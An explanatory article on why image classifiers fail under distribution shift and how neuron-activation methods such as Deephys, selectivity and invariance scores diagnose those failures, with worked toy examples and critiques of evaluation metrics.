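# Diagnosing neural network failures under distribution shift from neuron activations

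## Why networks fail on unfamiliar data and why confidence can miss it

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand. It usually works well on new data that resemble those examples and less well on data that differ, such as images from a hospital's new scanner. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Data from the same source as the training examples are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

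Networks often fail undetected on out-of-distribution (OOD) data because they can assign a wrong answer as high a probability as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of failure in neuron activations, the values that a network's individual units compute.

### From neurons to a confidence score

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In a convolutional network, a design widely used for images, a neuron outputs one number for each position in the image. The last layer computes one score per class,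 called a logit. Many methods in this field use activations from the layer before it, called the penultimate layer.

Suppose a small network with two inputs, two neurons and two classes, cat and dog, receives the input (1, 2). The first neuron adds the inputs and subtracts 1, so its activation is 2. The second neuron subtracts the second input from the first, which gives −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. The cat score is 1.5 times the first activation, minus the second activation, or 1.5 × 2 − 0 = 3. The dog score is 0.5 times the first activation, plus the second activation, or 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1.

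A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, cat gets 20.1/22.8 = 0.88 and dog gets 0.12. The larger probability, 0.88, is the simplest form of the network's output confidence.

### Two kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance or frequency while the correct labelling rule stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a cat is the same at night, and the network can still output it.

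In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that the network never learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane, so any label it outputs is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shifts. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on OOD detection with ensembles, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier ought to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) takes the opposite view for at least some of them, since a change in appearance can make the task ill-posed even when the classes stay the same. A photograph too dark to show the animal would be an example. Both positions are reasonable, so the label "OOD" depends partly on convention, unlike the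 correctness of the network's answer.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, and why

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three different tasks as one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Failure prediction means deciding whether the network's answer is wrong, wherever the input comes from. Explanation means finding what in the input or the network caused the error.

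In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observed that many papers on OOD detection promise to catch a classifier's mistakes but instead test whether a score separates one dataset from another. In their example, a classifier for apes and bears is shown an ape of a breed absent from its training data. If the network outputs "ape", it is correct, so a detector that raises an alarm has succeeded at OOD detection but failed at failure prediction. The same thing can happen in robot control. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that novelty detectors performed very unevenly across shifts, and suggested as a reason that a robot's internal representations may depart from the reference even when it completes the task.

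Networks also commonly fail without any distribution shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested it on held-out photographs from the same collection, so there was no shift for an OOD detector to find. The network misclassified 4.96% of them, and its average confidence on those errors was 80%.

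Neither kind of alarm is enough to explain a failure. Suppose the network labels a cat photographed at night "dog". It may have failed to detect the outline of the ears in the dark, or it may have learned to rely on a background that was correlated with dogs in the training photographs. Training on more night-time pictures might fix the first fault but not the second, and the network could report a confidence of 0.6 in either case.

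### Why confidence can stay high

Confidence can miss unfamiliar data partly because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores of the known classes. In the tiny network, scores of 3 and 1 gave a confidence of 0.88, and scores of −7 and −9 would give the same confidence, although both are very low. The network has no output for "neither", so the probabilities for cat and dog must add up to 1 even for an airplane. Li and colleagues argue that confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label fits best, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. If an airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network's confidence can be high. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a lead of 5 points over the other class is enough for a confidence above 99%.

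A second reason is the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

1. A ReLU neuron is either off, with activation zero, or on, in which case it passes its sum through unchanged. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the class scores are therefore a linear function of the input x plus a constant: scores = Vx + a, where V is a table of slopes with one row per class.
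2. A finite network has finitely many such patterns. They cut the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it.
3. Multiply x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight line. It can cross only finitely many borders, so beyond some distance it stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of V for that class. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. A tie would spoil this step, but as long as no two rows of V are identical, ties occur only for a negligible set of inputs.
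5. The confidence equals 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The tiny network becomes more confident as its input is scaled up. For the input α·(1, 2), the second neuron stays off, the first has activation 3α − 1, and the cat score exceeds the dog score by the same amount. The confidence is 0.88 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 2 and 0.9997 at α = 3. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, only delays this increase to larger α.

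Hein and colleagues also fed random noise to normally trained networks and measured the smallest scaling factor α that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Not all classifiers have this problem. Those built from radial basis functions, whose response fades with distance from the training points, provably give all classes almost equal probability when the input is far away. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in binary classification. ReLU networks that were fairly well calibrated on familiar data gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed around 0.5.

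It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel brightness is bounded. Hein and colleagues partly addressed this objection by forcing their scaled noise back into the permitted range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence, but a camera would not record noise like this.

A network's behavior far from its training data also depends on its architecture. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function does not by itself prevent unbounded outputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a parabola with a small network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, and its output grew without bound in both directions. Normalization can limit this growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne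 (2025) proved that a single layer norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range, keeps the expected output bounded however distant the input. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that predict a quantity, so it does not establish the same result for real classifiers. A bounded output can also still produce high confidence, since a lead of 8 points means 99.97%.

On ordinary benchmarks, confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs moved further from the training data, and that this constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) studied unfamiliar image collections with normal brightness. They traced the failures of confidence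 less to runaway extrapolation than to overlap, where unfamiliar images produce final-layer activations like those of familiar ones. The scaling theorem is best read as proof that confidence isn't guaranteed to fall on unfamiliar inputs. Overlap seems to be the more common danger, and it is also harder for the methods in this field to handle, because a detector that reads the same activations faces the same overlap.

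### The score to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This score, the maximum softmax probability, requires no extra computation or training. They tested it on both OOD detection and failure prediction.

The probabilities were poor when taken at face value, and a digit classifier given pure random noise had an average confidence of 91%. They were much better for ranking inputs, because real digits usually scored even higher. A randomly chosen digit outranked a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, correct answers outranked errors 93% of the time. The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. Its average confidence on words from weblogs, which are close to newspaper style, was 93%, and the ranking was right only 61% of the time.

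A method based on activations has to improve on this score to justify the extra computation. That has proved difficult, especially for failure prediction, and Shin and Kim (2026) still treat the score as the standard baseline in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Rounding can also make the comparison unfair. Jaeger and colleagues found that at the usual 32-bit precision, computers round many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, correct answers outranked errors 95% of the time at 64-bit precision but 86% at 32-bit, so rounding alone could make a rival method appear nine points better.

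### Measuring a detector

The table shows made-up results for a cat-and-dog classifier that learned from daytime photographs, in order of confidence.

| Confidence | Input | Familiar? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Cat by day | Yes | Right |
| 0.95 | Cat at night | No | Right |
| 0.90 | Dog by day | Yes | Right |
| 0.85 | Airplane | No | Wrong |
| 0.80 | Dog by day | Yes | Right |
| 0.70 | Dog at night | No | Right |
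| 0.60 | Cat by day | Yes | Wrong |
| 0.55 | Cat at night | No | Wrong |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For OOD detection, the positives are familiar inputs. The familiar input has the higher confidence in 10 of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input, so the AUROC is 0.63. For failure prediction, the positives are right answers. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 of the 15 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.87. The same eight confidence values are mediocre for one task and good for the other, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

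The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a single threshold, set so that at least 95% of familiar inputs pass. With four familiar inputs, all four must pass, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Three of the four unfamiliar inputs also pass, so the rate is 75%. This rate can be high even when the AUROC is high. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 95.3% but let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar images.

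The risk-coverage curve evaluates failure prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the network's answer, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Accepting the table's answers one at a time from the top down gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7 and 3/8. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these risks, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out. Here it is 0.160, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would still score 0.103, because three of the network's eight answers are wrong and full coverage includes them. Some researchers subtract that minimum and report the excess, which is 0.056 here.

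Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it reflects both how often the network errs and how well the score ranks its errors. AUROC covers only the ranking, so a method that alters the network can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including three of the same researchers, showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives excessive weight to the most confident errors. In the toy data, moving the airplane to the top of the table raises AURC from 0.160 to 0.389, worse than the 0.375 expected from a random order, although right answers still have higher confidence in 10 of 15 pairs. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. The same move raises AUGRC from 0.125 to 0.172, still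 better than the 0.211 expected from a random order. When Traub and colleagues re-scored 13 confidence measures with AUGRC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

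## Comparing what each neuron responds to before and after a shift

Measures such as AUROC describe how well a score ranks a network's errors, but they don't explain why the errors occur. One way to look for an explanation is to compare the images that most excite a neuron in familiar data with those that most excite it in unfamiliar data. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool for this comparison. The name is short for "deep electrophysiology", after the branch of neuroscience in which researchers show an animal various stimuli, record single cells and infer what each cell responds to.

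Deephys addresses only why a network fails. Its user must already have an ID dataset and an OOD dataset and, to compare categories, the correct labels for both. With the labeled datasets, the user can count the network's errors without looking at neurons, so the tool is useful only if it helps explain those errors.

### From recordings to an explanation

The analysis has five steps.

1. The user runs the trained network on both datasets and records the activation of every penultimate-layer neuron for every image.
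2. For each neuron, the tool displays the images with the highest activations, with those from the ID dataset next to those from the OOD dataset. If a neuron's top ID images are all orange 2s and its top OOD images are orange digits of every kind, the neuron probably responds to orange and not to the shape of a 2.
3. The tool divides the neuron's OOD activations by its highest activation on ID data. An activation of 5 becomes 0.5 if the ID maximum is 10.
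4. The user picks an image that the network misclassified, finds the neurons that were most active for it, and looks at the top images of those neurons.
5. The user does the same for a pair of categories that the network confuses, such as all the 0s that it labelled 2. This helps to separate neurons that are active across the whole group from those that one odd image happens to excite.

The third step is needed because every neuron has top images on every dataset, even if it barely responds to any of them. Without a common scale, a weak response would look like a strong one. According to Deephys' *Terminology*, the user chooses one dataset as the "normalizer", and the software divides each neuron's activations on the other datasets by its maximum on that one. A single image therefore sets each neuron's scale. If the ID data in the example contained one strange image with an activation of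 20, the normalized OOD activation would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, even though the network and the OOD data were the same.

The fourth step finds active neurons, which are not always the ones responsible for the error. A neuron raises the score for 2 relative to 0 by its activation times the difference between its last-layer weights for the two classes. A neuron with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 for both classes has no effect on the choice between them. A neuron with activation 1 and weights of 2 and −1 raises the relative score by 3, which multiplies the odds of 2 over 0 by about 20. The images that activate a neuron most also show only the extreme of what it responds to, so a label based on them can be too narrow.

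### Novelty and spuriousness

Sarkar and colleagues supplemented the pictures with two scores for each neuron. Both use the neuron's average activation over all images in each category.

The novelty score compares the neuron's highest category average on the two datasets:

novelty = max(0, highest ID category average − highest OOD category average)

If the neuron's highest category average is 0.8 on ID data and 0.5 on OOD data, the novelty is 0.3. A negative difference counts as 0. Sarkar and colleagues interpreted a positive score as a sign that the OOD images contain new information.

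The spuriousness score measures whether the neuron still prefers the categories in the same order:

spuriousness = 1 − |ρ|

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation between the category averages on the two datasets. With n categories and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a category's ranks by average on the two datasets. It equals 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rationale is that a neuron that detects the shape of a 2 should still respond most strongly to 2s after a change of colour. A neuron whose ranking changes was probably responding to a spurious feature, a cue that went with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere.

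### The orange zero

Sarkar and colleagues tested the tool on handwritten digits whose colours were correlated with their categories in the training data. They examined a layer of 50 neurons and compared the training colours with three kinds of shift: colours permuted among the digits, arbitrary colours, and colours that drifted from the original ones.

The network misread one 0 as a 2 because the 0 was orange. Comparing a neuron's top images on ID and OOD data makes such an error easy to understand. On ID data, a neuron that responds to orange has the same top images as one that responds to the shape of a 2, because the 2s are orange. Their top images differ only on OOD data, which includes orange digits that are not 2s.

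The table shows how the two scores would behave for such a neuron. The averages are made up, and the example has only four digits to keep the arithmetic short.

| Colours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Novelty | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Permuted | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Arbitrary, none near orange | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
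| Drifted | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

When the colours are permuted, the neuron's strong response moves from the 2s to the 0s. Its highest average is still 0.80, so the novelty is 0. The order of preference changes, with Σd² = 12 and ρ = −0.2, so the spuriousness is 0.8. When orange disappears, the neuron almost stops responding and the novelty rises to 0.68. The spuriousness is also fairly high, but it comes from differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between averages that are all close to zero. When the colours drift slightly, the neuron responds less to the 2s but still prefers them, so only the novelty rises.

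In the row for drifted colours, the neuron depends on colour as much as in the other rows, but its spuriousness score is 0. The score reflects whether the link between a cue and the categories has changed from one dataset to the other, so it cannot detect a spurious feature if the OOD data preserve that link.

### Photographs, sketches and a second architecture

The coloured digits are a favourable test because the experimenters planted the cue and knew what the tool should find. Sarkar and colleagues also studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared ImageNet images with three other sets that have the same classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that other researchers collected by following the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized ImageNet contains photographs with the textures of paintings.

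Both scores were low for ImageNetV2 and higher for the two sets in which the style of the images had changed. This makes sense, since a neuron that responds to fur texture has little to respond to in a line drawing. The result is modest, though, because anyone can see from the images that sketches differ more from the original photographs than new photographs do.

The experiments included a convolutional vision transformer, which combines the local filters of a convolutional network with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. The procedure requires only one activation per neuron for each image, so it works on this model without modification.

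The low scores for ImageNetV2 are harder to reconcile with the network's performance. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test images. Although they had tried to match the original collection procedure, their leading explanation was a difference between the two distributions, probably caused by annotators' subjective choices about which images to keep. The classifiers generalized poorly from "easy" images to "hard" ones, even though the hard ones were correctly labelled. A low score on both of Deephys' measures can therefore accompany a large loss of accuracy.

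### When accuracy falls and the scores stay low

Sarkar and colleagues encountered the same problem on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by about 10%, but novelty and spuriousness both stayed low. They looked at the images and attributed the errors to wrong labels and hard-to-recognise pictures.

The way the dataset was made makes this plausible. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that its makers took 12,000 images from the same source as the original and closely followed the original procedure. The paper attributes the shift to changes in how human annotators filtered the images. Such a shift can change the proportion of hard images without introducing any new kind of object or background.

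*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) provides independent evidence. Its networks classified 83% of the original test images correctly and 69% of those in CIFAR-10.2. To measure how difficult an image is, Şimşek and colleagues trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their class probabilities for the image. The entropy of this average is 0 if all the networks are certain of the same class, 0.69 if the probability is split evenly between two classes, and 2.3 if all ten classes are equally likely. The image's "confusion score" is the mean of this entropy over training, and it doesn't depend on the image's label.

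The average confusion score was 0.357 on the original test images and 0.538 on CIFAR-10.2. Low-scoring images had similar error rates in both sets, and high-scoring images accounted for most of the loss of accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 95% of easy images and 50% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 86% when 80% of the images are easy and 77% when 60% are, a loss of 9 points even though it is no worse at either kind of image. Şimşek and colleagues used a finer version of this calculation, with 40 levels of difficulty, to predict accuracy on the new sets from accuracy on the old one, and it explained much of the drop.

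This supports the part of Sarkar and colleagues' diagnosis about difficult images. Şimşek and colleagues also found that some of the errors on which their networks agreed involved wrong labels, such as cars labelled as trucks, but others involved spurious features. Across CIFAR-10 and its newer versions, the networks tended to classify planes over the sea as ships, dogs with pointy ears as cats, and birds with open wings against a blue sky as planes.

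A low spuriousness score doesn't rule out errors like these, because averages over a category can hide them. Suppose a neuron that responds to the sea has an activation of 0.9 for planes over water and 0.1 for other planes. If 5% of the planes are over water, the average for planes is 0.14. If that share doubles to 10%, the average rises to 0.18. The network might then mistake twice as many planes for ships. But if no other category's average lies between 0.14 and 0.18, the order of the categories doesn't change and the spuriousness remains 0.

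Images that are difficult for a network can also be recognisable to people. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper from the ImageNetV2 researchers, introduced CIFAR-10.1, another new version of CIFAR-10. Among the images that most of the paper's networks misclassified, people could recognise all the new ones. The paper also reports retraining a network with half of the new images added to the original training set. The network's accuracy on the other half was 85.06% in one run and 85.36% in another, compared with 84.9% without the added images. This is weak evidence, because with about 1,000 test images chance alone could move the result by a point, but it gives no sign that the network lacked some feature peculiar to the new set. If the same holds for CIFAR-10.2, calling an image "difficult" means that the network has trouble with it but doesn't explain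 why.

### What the scores leave out

The novelty score is positive when a neuron responds less strongly to its best OOD category than to its best ID category. The name is misleading because new content in the images is only one possible cause of a weaker response. For example, uniformly grey images would silence many neurons and could produce high novelty scores, although they contain less information than the training images.

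The score can also miss new content. If an unfamiliar texture raises a neuron's highest category average from 0.6 to 0.9, the difference is −0.3, which counts as 0. If no neuron responds to the new content, every activation can stay the same. For example, a network that has never learned anything about wheels might respond to a dog in a wheelchair exactly as it responds to other dogs. "Response loss" would be a better name for the score, and users could then look at the images to find out what is missing.

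The spuriousness score has a different fault, caused by the absolute value. Suppose that on ID data a neuron responds most strongly to cats, less to dogs and least to ships. The table gives the neuron's score for several orders of response strength on OOD data.

| Order after the shift, strongest first | ρ | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, ship | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, cat, ship | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog, ship, cat | −0.5 | 0.5 |
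| Ship, dog, cat | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the neuron's preferences have reversed completely. Here Σd² is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1 and the spuriousness is 0, the same as if nothing had changed. Exchanging only cat and dog gives a spuriousness of 0.5. A neuron that once supported the answer "cat" and now responds most to ships is surely a more serious problem than one whose order changed slightly, but it gets the lower score.

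Complete reversals are rare when there are many categories, but partial reversals cause the same problem. In the orange neuron example, one permutation of the colours gave a spuriousness of 0.8. Another permutation would give averages of 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the digits 0 to 3, so ρ would be −0.8 and the spuriousness only 0.2. In both cases, the neuron responds only to colour and the 0 is orange.

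The score can also be high for a neuron that has barely changed, because ranks ignore the size of the differences. For example, a neuron that responds to one category out of five might have averages of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on ID data, and 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on OOD data. Its preference is almost unchanged, and the other four averages are small enough to be noise. But Σd² is 20, so ρ is 0 and the spuriousness is 1, the highest possible value. This error matters because neurons with one strong preference are the easiest to interpret and the ones a user is most likely to examine.

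Simple changes would fix both faults. Using 1 − ρ without the absolute value would give a reversal the highest score instead of the lowest. Using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which accounts for the size of each average, would give 0.998 for the neuron with one strong preference.

Scores from datasets with different numbers of categories are not comparable either, because the same degree of disorder gives a higher score when there are more categories. If a shift randomly reordered a neuron's preferences, the average spuriousness would be about 0.73 with ten categories, as in digit datasets, and about 0.97 with a thousand, as in ImageNet.

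### Evidence that the tool helps

Sarkar and colleagues did not report a user study, so it is unknown whether people who use Deephys find the causes of failures more often, or faster, than people who just look at the misclassified images. Such a study is feasible. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) developed another method that explains failures through internal features. They tested whether crowd workers could interpret the features, and asked engineers with machine vision experience to try the method for debugging.

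Sarkar and colleagues also did not report an ablation, which would involve overwriting the suspected neurons and checking whether the network's answer changed. An even simpler test for the orange 0 is to give the same digit its training colour and run the network again. The colour explanation is convincing without this test because the experimenters controlled the link between colour and digit. But a natural photograph differs from the training images in many ways, and a neuron that is active during an error may have nothing to do with it.

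The only accuracy figure they reported was the fall on CIFAR-10.2, which the scores did not reflect. They did not analyse whether datasets with higher scores have lower accuracy, or whether neurons with higher scores contribute to more errors. Four of the five researchers examined a similar link a few months later, with a different measure. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images with single corruptions, such as blur or inverted colours, and tested them on 160 combinations. They measured how similarly each penultimate-layer neuron responded to the different single corruptions, a property called invariance. The typical neuron's invariance did not correlate with accuracy on the combinations. This result is not a test of novelty or spuriousness, but it is a reason not to assume that a plausible neuron score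 will track performance.

There is little sign that other researchers have adopted Deephys. It came out of a collaboration between the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) and the company Fujitsu, and the publication list on CBMM's page about the collaboration, *Fujitsu Laboratories Ltd*, gives it only as a preprint. The Deephys documentation offers a working visualizer and a program for exporting activations, but leaves the title of the accompanying paper blank.

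Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) also interpreted units by their top images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their units were the features of sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They collected the 25 ID training images that most strongly activated each feature and had GPT-5.5 describe what the images had in common. They then checked whether the descriptions of the features active for a new image fitted that image. The descriptions fitted ID images better than OOD images, under both covariate and semantic shift. Others can repeat this comparison, so it does not rely on a single user's impression, but it does not establish that the badly fitting features cause errors.

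Karmacharya and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the choice of layer in Deephys. They used a similarity score based on these features to separate ID from OOD images at several depths of a vision transformer. The last layer worked best for some OOD sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Earlier layers worked better for images of textures and for photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur. A user who compares only penultimate-layer neurons could therefore miss a shift that is easier to detect in earlier layers.

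## How selective and invariant neurons help a network generalize

Deephys shows how a neuron's responses change under a distribution shift, but not which responses would have kept the network accurate. An old hypothesis in neuroscience and machine learning is that useful neurons are both selective and invariant. Selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category than to others, and invariance is how little its response changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the viewing angle.

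Suppose a network learns to tell three car models apart, but its training images show the Ford Thunderbird only from the front. The table gives made-up average activations for two of the network's neurons, including activations for views missing from training.

| Neuron | Car | Front | Angled | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A | Lancer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A | Third model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
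| B | Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | Lancer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Third model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the class scores depend on only one of these neurons, with a weight of 5 for the Thunderbird and 0 for the other two cars. For a Thunderbird seen from the side, neuron A gives the right answer a lead of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and a confidence of 0.96. Neuron B gives all three cars a score of 0, so the network can only guess. Neuron B is more selective, since it never responds to another car, but that doesn't help at an angle where it doesn't respond to the Thunderbird. Invariance alone isn't enough either, because a neuron with the same activation for every image can't separate the cars.

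### Scoring a neuron from a grid

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, turned this idea into scores for convolutional networks (CNNs). For each neuron they filled in a grid like the ones above, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They then rescaled the grid so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. The row with the highest average is the neuron's preferred category, and the first two scores are:

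selectivity = (p − q) / (p + q)

invariance = 1 − (highest value in the preferred row − lowest value in that row)

Here p is the average of the preferred row and q is the average of all the other cells. Neuron A has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so its selectivity is 0.8. Its invariance is 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.8. Neuron B has a selectivity of 1 and an invariance of 0.

The networks in the study had to identify the viewpoint as well as the category, and a neuron that is selective for viewpoint cannot also be invariant to it. Madan and colleagues therefore calculated both scores a second time with rows and columns exchanged. They called a neuron a category neuron if its selectivity was higher for category than for viewpoint, and a viewpoint neuron otherwise. The third score, specialization, is the square root of the product of selectivity and invariance. For a category neuron, it combines selectivity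 for category with invariance to viewpoint. For a viewpoint neuron, it combines selectivity for viewpoint with invariance to category. Neuron A scores 0.8 and neuron B scores 0.

### Withholding combinations

The main test used 15,000 realistic computer renderings of five car models, with the viewing angle divided into five ranges. Madan and colleagues withheld five of the 25 model-angle combinations, with each model and each range appearing once among the five. The training images still included every car and every angle, but not those pairings. They trained networks on increasing numbers of the remaining combinations while keeping the number of images fixed. They ran the same experiment on photographs of toy vehicles and on handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

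Training on more combinations raised accuracy on the withheld ones, even though each combination had fewer images. It slightly lowered accuracy on new images of the combinations used in training. The gain on withheld combinations persisted when the researchers added the nearest angles first and more distant ones later, so it did not depend on training angles getting closer to the withheld angles.

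Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on withheld combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons. On familiar combinations the shared network was as good or slightly better, so a developer who tested only on familiar data could easily choose the wrong design.

Neurons were more specialized in networks that were more accurate on the withheld combinations. The median specialization score in the last convolutional layer rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks. In the car experiments, the differences were much larger for invariance than for selectivity.

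Madan and colleagues described this evidence as correlational. Part of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated, because the grid includes the withheld combinations. A neuron that stops responding to a Thunderbird from an unseen angle loses invariance on the same images that the network is likely to get wrong. Like the Deephys scores, specialization requires labelled images of the unfamiliar data.

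### Which orientations carry over

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, proposed that features shared between objects explain why a neuron can respond to a car at an angle missing from that car's training images. For example, a neuron that learns from some airplanes to detect a tail in any orientation may also detect the tail of an airplane whose training images show only a few orientations.

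They tested this with sets of 50 objects, such as 50 airplanes, and trained networks to identify the object in each image. Between 10 and 40 of the objects were "fully seen", meaning the training images covered every orientation. The rest were "partially seen", with training images from a limited range, for example a full turn around one axis and only small turns around the other two. Every object had 4,000 images. They then tested whether the networks could recognise partially seen objects in new orientations, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

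The networks did well in new orientations that were close to one from training, or that looked like a training image rotated within the picture plane, like a photograph turned upside down. In some cases they also recognised an object whose outline matched a familiar view, such as an airplane from behind after training on its front. In the remaining orientations, average accuracy was no better than chance. Increasing the number of fully seen objects helped mainly with rotations within the picture plane. Cooper and colleagues suggested that other rotations are harder because they hide some parts of the object behind others.

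A formula based on these three kinds of similarity had a correlation above 0.8 with accuracy across orientations. The researchers tuned the formula's parameters to maximize that correlation, so the correlation is better read as a measure of how well the formula fits these results than of how well it would predict new ones.

They then measured invariance in the penultimate layer. If a neuron's average activation for an object is a in the training orientations and b in a group of new ones, its invariance is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b). For example, activations of 0.8 and 0.6 give an invariance of 0.86. Networks with higher average invariance for partially seen objects were more accurate on them in new orientations. Invariance was also higher for the orientations the networks generalized to than for those they didn't. In most experiments, the invariance for partially seen objects was within about 0.1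 of that for fully seen objects, as one would expect if invariance spread from fully seen to partially seen objects through shared features.

The way neurons were selected weakens this result. Two activations close to zero would look invariant for a trivial reason, so Cooper and colleagues counted a neuron only if both a and b exceeded the 95th percentile of activity. But this rule also excludes any neuron that responds strongly in the training orientations and stops responding in the new ones, which is the clearest failure of invariance. The average therefore covers only neurons that stayed active.

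The fully seen objects are an exception to the link between invariance and accuracy. The networks recognised them almost perfectly in every orientation, even those with low invariance. If training covers every view of an object, a network can presumably use different neurons for different views, so low invariance alone does not mean that an answer is wrong.

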